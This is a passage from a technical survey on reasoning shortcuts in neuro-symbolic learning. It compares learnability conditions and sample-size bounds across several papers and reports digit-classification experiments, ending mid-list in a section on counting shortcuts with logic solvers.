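The accuracies are averages over three runs, and the 84% has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For M = 5, nearly every sample of this size is consistent with reading all 0s as 1, and a developer would need about 300,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing even one label 0. Misread 0s can account for only about 10 percentage points of the lost accuracy, however. Reading 1s as 2 is also hard to detect, since it changes the label only when all five digits are 0 or 1, which happens about once in 3,000 examples. The researchers also computed the loss from only some of the concept vectors compatible with each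 label. For the label 9 with M = 5, there are 40,951 such vectors. (The paper gives 5 × 9⁴ = 32,805, which counts only the vectors with exactly one 9.)

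## Several classifiers and unknown rules

The guarantees so far assume that one classifier processes every part of the input and that the rule is known. Many tasks violate one of these assumptions. A photographed calculation contains digits and an operator sign, which need different classifiers, and a developer may know that a label is a weighted total without knowing the weights. Wang and colleagues relax each assumption separately, but each time they have to add an assumption about how inaccurate a classifier can be.

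### Digits and an operator sign

In one example, each input consists of two images of digits from 1 to 9 and one image of a sign, either + or ×. The label is the result of the calculation. One classifier reads both digits and another reads the sign.

If every digit image shows a 2, the label is always 4, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so the labels contain no information about the sign. No other digit from 1 to 9 causes this problem, since d + d = d × d only if d is 0 or 2.

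Multi-unambiguity excludes such cases. Suppose each classifier gives a single value to all the parts it reads. The rule is multi-unambiguous if changing any one classifier's value, on all of its parts at once, always changes the label. With a single classifier, this is M-unambiguity. Wang and colleagues restore the condition in the example by allowing only the digits 3 to 9, although removing the 2 would be enough.

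The condition is strict when each classifier takes only one part as input, because changing any single concept must then change the label. The driving rule does not meet this condition if separate classifiers detect pedestrians and red lights, because when both are present, changing either value leaves the label as "stop".

As with M-unambiguity, a rule that fails the condition can still be learnable from a particular distribution. If all nine digits occur with both signs, some examples show 1 + 1 with the label 2. No product of two equal digits is 2, so classifiers that read all 1s alike and all plus signs alike must read + correctly. Sums of equal digits then determine every digit, and 3 × 3 = 9 determines the multiplication sign.

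### Errors that cancel

Multi-unambiguity covers changes by only one classifier at a time, but two classifiers can make errors that cancel. Wang and colleagues give the example of adding two digits, with a separate classifier for each position. If the first image is always a 1 and the second always a 7, classifiers that read them as 7 and 1 still give the sum 8. The same can happen when one classifier reads digits and another reads signs, even without the digit 2. If every example shows 8 + 8, reading it as 4 × 4 also gives 16.

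They therefore assume bounded risk, meaning that there is a constant R < 1 such that every classifier in each family misreads at most a share R of its images. The two-digit sum shows how this helps. Let R₁ and R₂ be the concept risks of the two classifiers. The sum is wrong whenever exactly one of them makes a mistake, so for independent images

label risk ≥ R₁(1 − R₂) + R₂(1 − R₁).

If the label risk is 0, then R₁ and R₂ are either both 0 or both 1, and bounded risk rules out the second case. More generally, each concept risk is at most the label risk divided by 1 − R. When 1% of sums are wrong, each classifier misclassifies at most 2% of its images if R = 0.5, and at most 10% if R = 0.9.

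For any multi-unambiguous rule, Wang and colleagues prove that the concept risks of the n classifiers add up to at most the order of (label risk)^(1/M\*), where M\* is the largest number of parts that one classifier reads. The leading factor in the number of examples is

n × c₀^(2M\*−2) / (ε^(M\*) × (1 − R)^M),

where c₀ is the largest number of values a concept can take and M is the total number of parts. For the two-digit sum and ε = 5%, this factor is 160 if R = 0.5 and 4,000 if R = 0.9.

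Wang and colleagues call bounded risk a mild assumption because it requires only that classifiers be slightly better than totally wrong. However, it applies to every classifier in the family, including those that training never reaches, and a flexible network can represent a totally wrong classifier. If the distribution contains a single image for each classifier, every classifier has risk 0 or 1. The assumption then holds only if every classifier in the family is already correct, which leaves nothing to learn. In practice the bound must come from other information, and Wang and colleagues suggest a small set of directly labelled images.

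Multi-unambiguity is still necessary when risk is bounded. If all digits are 2s and the two signs are equally common, a classifier that classifies every sign as + has a risk of only 0.5 and never produces a wrong label.

### Choosing the rule from a family

When the rule is unknown, the learner receives a family of candidate rules that contains the true one, and chooses a classifier and a candidate together. A classifier's label risk is the lowest risk that any candidate achieves with it. This makes shortcuts easier, because a candidate may turn wrong readings into the right labels.

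Suppose the candidate rules are the weighted sums αg₁ + βg₂ in which α and β are not both 0. The true rule is the plain sum, and every image shows a 3, so the label is always 6. If the classifier mistakes some of the 3s for 5s, the predicted pairs include (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (5, 5). Changing a 3 to a 5 changes the weighted sum by 2α in the first position and by 2β in the second. A rule could therefore give all four pairs the label 6 only if both weights were 0, so every candidate gives at least one pair the wrong label.

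Wang and colleagues turn this argument into a definition. A family is unambiguous if, for any two different values i and j, every candidate rule gives at least one of the vectors whose entries are all i or j a label different from the true label of (i, …, i). Because the true rule is unknown, a developer can instead check the sufficient condition that no candidate gives all of these vectors the same label. Weighted sums meet this condition.

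Their counterexample is the family w₁g₁ + w₂g₁² + w₃g₂² + w₄g₂ with four nonzero weights. The true rule is g₁ − g₁² + g₂ − g₂² and a candidate is g₁ − g₁² − g₂ + g₂². Since 0 and 1 both equal their own squares, both rules give 0 for every pair of 0s and 1s, and the labels cannot distinguish 0 from 1. Even a learner who knew the true rule would have this difficulty, because that rule alone gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same label.

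### Every class must sometimes be recognised

An unambiguous family of rules is not enough to guarantee the intended concepts. Suppose the true rule is g₁ − g₂. The family of weighted sums contains both this rule and −g₁ + g₂. A classifier that reads every digit g as 9 − g misreads all ten digits, but it fits all labels with the second rule, because −(9 − g₁) + (9 − g₂) = g₁ − g₂.

The theorem therefore also requires a constant r > 0 such that every classifier in the family correctly classifies inputs from each class with probability at least r. This is stronger than bounded risk, which would allow a classifier to misclassify every 4 as long as it classified some other digits correctly.

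The requirement works because it mixes correct and incorrect readings. Suppose the classifier sometimes reads an image of class i as j. When all M images have class i, the classifier reads some as i and others as j, and every combination has a positive probability. One of these combinations is the vector on which the candidate rule gives the wrong label. Its probability is at least (r × e(i, j))^M, where e(i, j) is again the probability that a random image has class i and the classifier reads it as j. The rest of the earlier proof for known M-unambiguous rules then gives

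concept risk ≤ (c(c − 1))^((M−1)/M) × (label risk)^(1/M) / r.

This is the earlier bound divided by r. With two digits, r = 0.5 and a label risk of 0.01%, the bound rises from 9.5% to 19%. Wang and colleagues state the result as an upper bound on concept risk of order (label risk)^(1/M). The leading factor in their sample size is c^(2M−2) / (rε)^M, or 160,000 for two digits at r = 0.5 and ε = 5%. The sample size also grows with the complexity of the rule family, because the examples must rule out bad combinations of a rule and a classifier.

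### Weighted sums with unknown weights

To test this setting, Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums of two, three and four MNIST digits. The weights were whole numbers from 1 to 5. Existing neuro-symbolic systems require a fixed rule, so the researchers added a second neural classifier to learn the weights.

They compared DeepProbLog, Scallop and abductive learning with three other systems. NeurASP combines neural networks with answer set programming, a language for logical rules. NeuroLog finds the concept vectors compatible with a label and trains on the semantic loss. Softened symbol grounding samples possible concept vectors. Some runs started from a classifier that had been pretrained on 16 labelled images and had an accuracy of 58%. The table gives the mean digit accuracy over ten runs, without and with this pretraining.

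| System | M = 2 | M = 2, pretrained | M = 3 | M = 3, pretrained | M = 4 | M = 4, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 98% | 98% | – | – | – | – |
| NeuroLog, all vectors | 97% | 97% | 61% | 97% | – | – |
| DeepProbLog, exact | 96% | 96% | – | – | – | – |
| Scallop, k = 4 | 97% | 97% | 53% | 97% | 51% | 78% |
| Scallop, k = 1 | 97% | 97% | 21% | 97% | 36% | 54% |
| NeuroLog, k = 5 | 48% | 87% | 27% | 84% | 29% | 46% |
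| DeepProbLog, approximate | 34% | 80% | 24% | 27% | 18% | 26% |
| Softened symbol grounding | 40% | 49% | – | – | – | – |
| Abductive learning | 9% | 11% | – | – | – | – |

Most systems trained on 4,000 examples for M = 2 and M = 3 and on 10,000 for M = 4. Abductive learning and softened symbol grounding used 10,000 examples even for M = 2.

For two digits, the better systems reached 96% to 98% without any labelled digits. An ordinary supervised classifier reached 93% with 4,000 samples and 96% with 8,000. Wang and colleagues count the comparison with 4,000 samples as a win for weak supervision, but 4,000 pairs contain 8,000 images.

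The set-up did not force the classifiers to recognise every class, a requirement that Wang and colleagues suggest could be relaxed. It was unnecessary here because the weights are positive. If all pairs of digits occur, a classifier can fit the labels under other positive weights only if its output is an increasing straight-line function of the true digit. The only such function that maps the digits 0 to 9 to digits is the identity. Misreading each digit g as 9 − g would require negative weights.

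This argument also holds for three and four digits, yet accuracy fell sharply. At M = 3, pretraining on 16 images raised NeuroLog's accuracy from 61% to 97% and that of Scallop with k = 1 from 21% to 97%, with the same rule and number of sums. The data were therefore sufficient to train a good classifier, and the low accuracies came at least partly from where training started. Computation is another obstacle, because digits and weights together have 50^M combinations, or 2,500 for M = 2 and 6.25 million for M = 4. Exact NeuroLog could not handle M = 4, and NeurASP could not handle M = 3.

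Abductive learning's accuracy stayed at about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. Wang and colleagues do not establish why. The version Yang and colleagues tested did far better, but it used a known rule.

### Learning the inference layer freely

A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts before the label, but it learns the inference layer from data, with no list of candidate rules. Developers often train such models with concept annotations. Without annotations, training doesn't link the outputs to named concepts, so a person has to work out afterwards what each output represents.

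Bortolotti and colleagues therefore judge the concept mapping α and the learned layer β as a pair. The pair has the intended semantics if it meets two requirements:

- Each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, although the concepts may be in a different order and their values may have been renamed one-to-one.
- The inference layer undoes the reordering and renaming and then applies the true rule.

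In the driving task, a model that swaps the pedestrian and red-light outputs can satisfy this definition. A developer can find the swap by comparing the outputs with a few annotated images, then correct the names. Under a fixed rule, the same swap was a dangerous shortcut because the rule had already assigned the names. A model that reports a red light for both pedestrians and red lights does not satisfy the definition, because renaming its outputs cannot recover which one was present.

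A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair (α, β) that gives every training label correctly but lacks the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues count the deterministic shortcuts by counting all deterministic pairs that fit the labels and subtracting those with the intended semantics. For k concepts with c values each, there are k! × (c!)^k intended pairs, so two bits have 2 × 2² = 8.

| Task with full support and an unrestricted extractor | Shortcuts with the rule given | Fitting pairs with the layer learned | Joint shortcuts |
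|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two bits | 3 | 96 | 88 |
| 2g₁ + g₂ on two bits | 0 | 24 | 16 |

In the second row, each vector has its own label. This prevented all shortcuts when the rule was given, but a learned layer permits new ones. For example, the extractor can output g₁ and the exclusive-or of g₁ and g₂. These two bits still determine the label, so the layer can learn to map them to it, but the second bit depends on both true concepts instead of g₂ alone.

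The same construction works for every rule. An unrestricted extractor can permute the concept vectors in any way, and a freely learned layer can undo the permutation. With two or more concepts, some of these permutations mix the concepts, so the number of joint shortcuts is never 0. (When Bortolotti and colleagues specialise their formula to a given rule, they subtract only the identity. Their definition would also accept some other pairs, such as swapping 0 and 1 in exclusive-or, which leaves the rule unchanged.)

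### When both parts are identifiable

A shared classifier removes these shortcuts for digit addition. If it mapped two different digits i and j to the same value, the layer would receive identical inputs for the pairs (i, i) and (j, j) and could not output their different labels, 2i and 2j. So the classifier must give every digit its own value. If all 100 pairs occur in training, the labels determine the whole layer once the classifier is fixed. There are 10! = 3,628,800 fitting solutions, one for each way of naming the digits, and all have the intended semantics.

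The argument applies to every M-unambiguous rule with a shared classifier and full support. Full support matters more here than under a fixed rule, because the layer can return any output for a combination absent from the training data.

In the parity task, by contrast, the label records only whether the sum of two digits is even or odd, so the classifier can reduce each digit to its parity. With the digits 0 to 3, a shared classifier has 31 shortcuts when the rule is given, and 55,296 joint shortcuts when the layer is a learned table. Most of the increase comes from table entries that the model never uses, and ignoring them leaves 60 joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues report 63 and about 111,000, which match a count that also lets the extractor output the two digits in reverse order. (Their text gives the range as 0 to 4, but the totals match the four digits 0 to 3.) For eight digits,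 they estimate 260,000 ordinary shortcuts and 5 × 10²⁰ joint ones.

The identifiability theorem for fixed rules extends to learned layers under the same assumptions about the data. If no deterministic joint shortcut exists, maximum likelihood and extremality together guarantee the intended semantics.

Concept bottleneck models meet these conditions only approximately. With finite weights, their final softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, so they cannot attain the maximum. Bortolotti and colleagues prove extremality for layers that come close, meaning that for each concept vector one label's score exceeds all others by a large margin. With the 19 labels of digit addition, a margin of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 gives the chosen label a probability of at least 98%. In a model trained on digit addition, extremality held for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and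 the largest violation was about 0.001.

They also mention a concurrent result by Goyal and colleagues, who prove that a variant of the concept bottleneck model with a sparsity penalty recovers the intended concepts.

### Addition and parity in trained models

Bortolotti and colleagues compared digit addition with digit parity. Addition has no joint shortcuts when the model processes the digits separately, while parity has many. Both data sets contain 42,000 training examples and all 100 digit pairs. DeepProbLog received the rule, while the other models learned it. Deep Symbolic Learning uses fuzzy logic to learn a table of symbolic rules, and a variant uses probabilistic logic instead.

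The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. To score the concepts, the researchers first matched the learned values to the true digits as well as possible. To score the layer, they gave it the true digits under the same matching.

| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: layer | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
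| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The concept score of 0.07 is what a model would get by reducing each digit to its parity. Such a model uses only two values, which might be matched to 0 and 1. It then labels every 0 and every 1 correctly, but only a fifth of the images it labels 0 are actually 0s. The F1 score is 1/3 for each of these two digits and 0 for the other eight, which averages 0.067. The researchers' measure of concept collapse supports this explanation, since it shows that Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant use only two of the ten values.

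Even for addition, good labels did not always imply good concepts. The concept bottleneck model in the table was trained with a small extra loss term that encourages it to use all concept values. Without this term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its layer score to 0.37. This does not contradict the theorem, because the model was further from maximum likelihood, with a log loss of 0.26 instead of 0.11.

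### Pairs missing from training

In a second version of the parity task, the training set had no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, and subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. On the missing pairs the result is −1, which is not a valid label. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on this data with different kinds of extra supervision.

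| Extra supervision | Label score on the kinds of pairs seen in training | Label score on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Annotating the digits was not enough, because the layer still had no examples of an even digit followed by an odd one. The result for rule supervision alone is harder to explain. Parity does not depend on the order of the digits, so a shared classifier that outputs definite digits and fits the training labels under the true rule would also give the right labels for the missing pairs. Either the layer did not learn the rule, or the extractor gave it mixed probabilities and the layer behaved differently on those than on definite digits.

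The pattern extends to more complex images. On Clevr, a data set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 on labels, 0.19 on concepts and 0.01 on the layer. On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, it scored 0.62 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on the layer. The BDD-OIA model was far from maximum likelihood, so its poor concepts may reflect incomplete training as well as shortcuts.

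For parity, the researchers also trained the concept bottleneck model with a penalty for poor image reconstruction, a penalty for leaving concept values unused, and contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image similar outputs. Contrastive learning reduced the merging of digits, but none of the three improved the concept or layer scores beyond what concept annotations achieved. In the preprint, Bortolotti and colleagues report similarly limited effects for the probabilistic variant of Deep Symbolic Learning.

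## Learnability as a unique solution

M-unambiguity depends only on the rule, so it can give a guarantee for every distribution of images. But some rules fail it even though they cause no shortcuts on the data a developer has, such as comparing two digits when all pairs occur. He and Li proposed a condition that depends on both the rule and the training data. They returned to a known rule and a single shared classifier, and treated each training example as a constraint on what the classifier's outputs can mean.

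### Turning a task into a constraint problem

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each variable may take, and constraints that the values must satisfy together. A sudoku is one example, with the empty cells as variables. To derive such a problem from a learning task, He and Li assume that the classifier already sorts the images into the right groups, so that one group contains all the images of a 4 and only those. The classifier then only has to learn which number each group represents.

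For a task with ten digits, the derived constraint satisfaction problem has

- ten variables V₀, …, V₉, where Vᵢ is the number that the classifier assigns to images of the digit i,
- the numbers 0 to 9 as the possible values of each variable,
- one constraint for each training example, which requires the rule to give the correct label when applied to the variables of its images.

In digit addition, an image of a 4 and an image of a 5 with the label 9 give the constraint V₄ + V₅ = 9. The intended solution is Vᵢ = i for every digit.

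The assumption about groups restricts the hypothesis space, which is the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. If g(x) is the true digit in an image x, the restricted space F\* contains only classifiers f such that, for any two images x₁ and x₂,

f(x₁) = f(x₂) if and only if g(x₁) = g(x₂).

A classifier in F\* must read all images of a digit alike and cannot merge two digits. It therefore differs from the intended classifier only by a permutation of the ten numbers, which leaves 10! = 3,628,800 possibilities. It also means that no two variables can have the same value. (The formal definition does not list this as a constraint, but the solution counts in the paper include it.)

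### The theorem

Let B be the set of concept vectors that occur in the data. The theorem assumes that B is finite and that each vector in it has probability at least κ > 0. For a learner that minimises label error within F\*, He and Li prove that

- if the derived problem has exactly one solution, the task is learnable, and the concept risk is at most ε when the number of training examples N satisfies N > (1/κ) × log(|B|/ε),
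- if it has more than one solution, the task is not learnable.

The first part follows from bounding the probability that the sample misses a concept vector. A particular vector is missing from N examples with probability at most (1 − κ)^N, which is at most e^(−κN). The probability that at least one vector is missing is therefore at most |B| × e^(−κN). If none is missing, the sample contains every constraint, and only the intended classifier fits all the labels.

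For the second part, suppose there are two solutions. Either could be the true reading of the images, and both would produce the same training data, so no learner can determine which is true, however many examples it is given.

With uniform digits and two images per example, |B| = 100 and κ = 0.01, so the formula gives 760 pairs for ε = 5%. The general theorem for M-unambiguous rules required about 5 billion pairs, times a constant, for a classifier family of dimension 1,000. The formula gives a smaller number because F\* assumes that the classifier can already tell the digits apart, so the pairs are needed only to determine which number belongs to which group.

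In the proof, ε bounds the probability that some concept vector is missing from the sample. This is the chance of failure, so the formula has no separate δ for it. With samples of 760 pairs, the concept risk is exactly 0 at least 95% of the time.

### A task with two solutions

Suppose the label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by 9, and all pairs of digits occur. For two images of the same digit i, 2Vᵢ and 2i must have the same remainder. Multiplying both by 5 gives 10Vᵢ and 10i, which have the same remainders as Vᵢ and i, so Vᵢ and i must also have the same remainder.

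This determines the digits 1 to 8. The digits 0 and 9 both have remainder 0, so each of V₀ and V₉ can be 0 or 9. They must differ in F\*, which leaves two solutions, the intended one and one that swaps 0 and 9.

He and Li define the disagreement d as the number of variables that do not have the same value in all solutions. In this example, d = 2 and the number of concept values, L, is 10. With unlimited data, the average concept risk over all classifiers in F\* that minimise the label risk is at most d/L, here 0.2. The intended classifier has concept risk 0 and the swapped one has 0.2, so the average is 0.1.

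The bound holds because all solutions agree on the other L − d values. The intended reading is one of the solutions, so they all classify these values correctly. If all values are equally common, the error of each solution, and therefore the average error, is at most d/L. (A passage in the paper's appendix mistakenly calls d/L a lower bound.) The bound can fail if some values are more common than others. For example, if 0 and 9 made up half of all images, the swapped classifier would misread 50% of them.

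Disagreement can be large even when there are few solutions. With division by 8, a classifier can independently swap 0 with 8 and 1 with 9, which gives four solutions and a disagreement of 4. With division by 10, the label is the last digit of the sum. There are only two solutions, but the second is the earlier shortcut that shifts every digit by 5, so d/L = 1.

### Classifiers that merge digits

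A real network may give two digits the same reading, which no mapping in F\* does. If every concept vector occurs in training, such a merger cannot create a shortcut in a task with a unique solution. Suppose a classifier fits every label and gives digits i and j the same reading. Replacing an i with a j then never changes the predicted label, so it never changes the true label. Swapping i and j would then be a second solution in F\*, which contradicts uniqueness.

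The argument fails when the support has gaps. Suppose the label is the "and" of two bits and the training set contains only the pairs labelled 0, which are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 would turn (0, 0) into (1, 1), whose label is 1, so the intended reading is the only solution in F\*. But a classifier that reads every image as 0 also fits the labels.

The disagreement bound can fail even with full support. In the task with division by 8, a classifier can read the digits 0 to 9 as 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each reading differs from the true digit by 4, so the sum changes by 8, 0 or −8 and its remainder stays the same. This classifier misreads every image, although d/L is only 0.4. It lies outside F\* because it merges 0 with 8 and 1 with 9.

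F\* also excludes classifiers that classify two images of the same digit differently. This matters mainly for finite samples. If every image appears only once in the training set, a sufficiently flexible network can fit each sum with any compatible pair of digits. He and Li therefore suggest pretraining, which tends to group similar images before the network is trained on any labels.

### Experiments with modular addition

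He and Li pretrained their networks and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Addition and multiplication have unique solutions, and reducing the label error on these tasks also reduced the concept error for numbers of one to four digits. They then varied the divisor k in modular addition, which changes the number of solutions.

The table compares the digit accuracies measured with 120,000 training examples with two values from the theory. The first is the accuracy the disagreement bound guarantees in F\*. The second is the average accuracy over all solutions, which follows from counting the digits each permutation leaves unchanged.

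| k | Solutions | Disagreement | Accuracy guaranteed in F\* | Average over solutions | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 90% | 91% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | 40% | 70% | 77% |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 144 | 10 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 864 | 10 | 0% | 30% | 53% |
| 2 | 28,800 | 10 | 0% | 10% | 33% |

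All the trained networks did at least as well as the bound, though the bound guarantees nothing for k ≤ 5. The result for k = 5 does not test the theorem, because the theorem concerns classifiers that minimise label error and label accuracy was only 49%. Label accuracy was 98% for every other k in the table.

Pretraining did not keep the networks inside F\*. For k = 3, the published confusion matrix shows a network that reads 1, 4 and 7 as 7; 2, 5 and 8 as 8; and 0, 6 and 9 as 0. The digits in each group have the same remainder, so merging them leaves every label correct.

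Training one classifier on two divisors together can remove the ambiguity. The remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine the remainder after division by 12, which leaves only one solution for the digits 0 to 9. Digit accuracy was 53% with divisor 3 alone, 60% with divisor 4 alone, and 99% with both. The remainders after division by 2 and by 3 determine only the remainder after division by 6, which leaves 16 solutions. Accuracy with that pair reached 72%.

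The same pattern appears in all 28 pairs of different divisors from 2 to 9. In the 20 pairs with a unique solution, the networks read 99% of digits correctly. In the other eight, accuracy ranged from 47% to 93%.

He and Li also tested BDD-OIA, the dashcam data set with 21 yes-or-no concepts. They found 74,240 solutions with a disagreement of 15.

| Method | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
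| Logic tensor networks | 27% | 20% |
| DeepProbLog | 45% | 0% |
| Abductive learning | 75% | 67% |
| Abductive learning with several candidate vectors | 61% | 88% |

These results provide little evidence for or against the disagreement bound, because none of the methods came close to minimising the label error. The method that predicted concepts best was only second best at predicting labels. The 0% for DeepProbLog is also hard to interpret if the score counts individual concepts, since random guessing would get half of them right.

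### The difference of two digits

Subtraction shows how the unique-solution condition differs from M-unambiguity. When the label is the signed difference g₁ − g₂ of two digits, every pair of equal digits has the label 0, so the rule is not M-unambiguous. If all images show the same digit, the labels do not determine which digit it is.

Now suppose that all 100 pairs of digits occur. The constraints are Vᵢ − Vⱼ = i − j for all i and j, or equivalently Vᵢ − i = Vⱼ − j. A classifier that fits every label must therefore add the same constant t to every digit. It maps 0 to t and 9 to 9 + t, and both must be digits from 0 to 9, so t = 0 and the solution is unique.

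The theorem of He and Li also covers subtraction, although they do not list it as an example. One classifier reads both images, and all 100 concept vectors occur with positive probability. For uniform digits, κ is 0.01 and 760 pairs are enough, as for addition. The derivation did not assume that different digits have different readings, so it also excludes classifiers that merge digits.

The solution is unique only if the difference is signed. Absolute differences allow a second solution, the earlier shortcut that reads every digit i as 9 − i, which disagrees with the intended solution on all ten digits.

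The guarantee for signed differences also depends on which digits occur. If no image shows a 0, a classifier can read every digit as one lower without changing any difference. Addition does not have this problem, because the sum of two equal digits determines that digit regardless of which other digits occur.

Rare digits cause a similar problem. Suppose 0.1% of images show a 0 and the other nine digits are equally common. One classifier in F\* reads 0 as 9 and every other digit as one lower. It misreads every image, but it gets a difference wrong only when exactly one of the two digits is 0, which happens in 0.2% of pairs. It would also get every sum wrong.

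The sample-size formula reflects this through κ. A pair of 0s now has a probability of one in a million, so the formula requires 7.6 million pairs instead of 760. He and Li define learnability as a guarantee for any distribution, but their sample size holds only for distributions with the given support and κ. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for M-unambiguous rules does not depend on a given support or κ, but it requires the images to be drawn independently from one distribution.

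If the data contain every vector (i, …, i) that repeats a single value, M-unambiguity implies a unique solution, because the label of each such vector determines Vᵢ. He and Li object that realistic inputs, such as those in autonomous driving, often contain no such repetitions. This limitation is valid, but the driving example also violates the assumption that one classifier reads separate images, since the pedestrian and the red light appear in the same photograph.

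He and Li use a general-purpose constraint solver to find the solutions, although Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding uniqueness is coNP-complete.

### The rank criterion

In *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, Tao, Huang and colleagues (2023) derive a different condition, which uses the frequencies of the concept values. They consider each image separately and record its position in the training example and the label of that example.

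These facts define a probability matrix with one row for each concept value and one column for each combination of position and label. The entry in row j is the probability that an image with the value j has that position and label. If Q(j, s) is the entry for the combination s, then for an image x

p(s | x) = Σ Q(j, s) × p(j | x), summed over all values j.

The learner can estimate the left side from the observed positions and labels. If Q is also known, the learner can solve these equations for p(j | x) when the matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Tao and colleagues prove that minimising the cross-entropy loss for predicting s in this way then recovers the same classifier as ordinary supervised training on the true concepts. The theorem concerns the full distribution and assumes that, once an image's value is known, its appearance gives no further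 information about its position or label.

For the "and" of two uniform bits, the columns are the first and second positions with the label 0, followed by the same positions with the label 1:

- row for the bit 0: (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0),
- row for the bit 1: (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

The rows are not multiples of each other, so the matrix has full row rank. If the training set contains only pairs with the label 0, both rows become (1/2, 1/2) and the rank falls to 1, even though this task had a unique solution in F\*. The matrix does not include which images occur together, so it leaves out the pair (0, 0) that ruled out the swap.

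The matrix can also have full row rank when the derived constraint problem has more than one solution. For exclusive-or with uniform bits, both rows are (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), so the criterion fails. If 90% of the bits are 0, the matrix has full row rank, for the same reason that the transition matrix was invertible in the earlier example with unequal frequencies, but the derived constraint problem still has two solutions. Neither condition therefore implies the other.

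For independent digits, subtraction satisfies the rank criterion whenever all ten digits occur. If the first digit is i and the second is 0, the difference is i. No smaller first digit can produce this difference, so each row has a positive entry where all the rows above it have 0. The same argument works for sums, using the result i + 9, and for products, using 9i.

Tao and colleagues tested the criterion on digit addition. On MNIST, the method that uses the matrix classified 98.0% of digits correctly, compared with 92.0% for abductive learning that chooses randomly among compatible digit pairs. On KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, the accuracies were 90.0% and 73.2%.

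They also trained classifiers on handwritten equations, all of them correct, such as 1 + 1 = 10 in binary. Binary equations use four symbols and their matrix has rank 4, so the criterion holds, and the methods classified more than 99% of MNIST symbols correctly. Decimal equations use 12 symbols but their matrix has rank only 7, and the matrix method's accuracy fell below 50%. In tests with bases from 2 to 10, performance dropped for bases above 5, which use more than seven symbols.

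Equations can contain enough information for some learners even when the rank is low. Suppose the classifier reads the plus and equals signs correctly and the data include all correct decimal equations with one-digit numbers. The digit readings must satisfy Vᵢ + Vⱼ = Vᵢ₊ⱼ, so Vᵢ = i × V₁. Since V₉ cannot exceed 9, V₁ is either 0 or 1. The classifier therefore reads either every digit as 0 or every digit correctly, and F\* excludes the first option. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work that learned from decimal equations by assuming that images of the same symbol resemble each other, an assumption close to the one behind F\*.

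They also try to explain why ordinary abductive learning works, by proving that the matrix method's loss is at most the abductive loss plus a constant. The constant is log m − log b, where m is the number of positions and b is the probability of the rarest label. For uniform digit addition it equals log 2 + log 100 = 5.3. But a classifier that ignores the image and gives every digit a probability of 10% has a matrix loss of at most log 38 = 3.6, because there are 38 combinations of position and sum. This is below 5.3, so the bound doesn't explain why abductive learning works for digit addition.

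### The conditions side by side

The table applies each condition to two independent, uniformly distributed inputs, which are bits for exclusive-or and digits from 0 to 9 for the other rules. All the conditions assume a known rule that gives each concept vector one label. "Yes" means the condition holds and its guarantee applies.

| Condition | Network | Data | What the rule must satisfy | Exclusive-or | Sum | Product | Signed difference |
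|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts by the counting formula, unrestricted | Any function of the whole input | Known support, unlimited examples | Only the identity fits every label | No | No | No | No |
| No shortcuts by the counting formula, shared | One classifier for all parts | Known support, unlimited examples | Only the identity fits every label | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge complexity of V − 1 | Any function of the whole input | Known label frequencies | Each label in the data has one concept vector | No | No | No | No |
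| M-unambiguity | One classifier for all parts, finite Natarajan dimension | Any distribution with independent parts | Vectors that repeat different values have different labels | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unique solution | One classifier in F\* | Known support, each vector with probability at least κ | Only the intended values satisfy all constraints | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full row rank | One classifier, trained with the matrix | Known frequencies, unlimited examples | No row of the matrix is a weighted sum of the others | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

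## Checking a task for shortcuts before training

A designer who knows the rule and the concept combinations in the training data can look for shortcuts before training. The counting formula reduces this to a finite search, but the number of mappings grows so quickly that the search usually needs a logic solver.

### Counting mappings with logical formulas

rsbench, a suite of benchmark tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024, includes a counting tool called countrss. As Takemura and colleagues describe the method, it generates every possible true concept vector and encodes the count as a satisfiability problem. Such a problem asks whether the variables of a logical formula can take values that make the formula true.

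The sum of two bits gives a small example of such an encoding. With a shared classifier, two yes-or-no variables describe the whole mapping. Let a₀ mean "the classifier reads 0 as 1" and a₁ mean "the classifier reads 1 as 1". Each pair in the data adds a condition:

- (0, 0) with the sum 0 requires a₀ to be false,
- (1, 1) with the sum 2 requires a₁ to be true,
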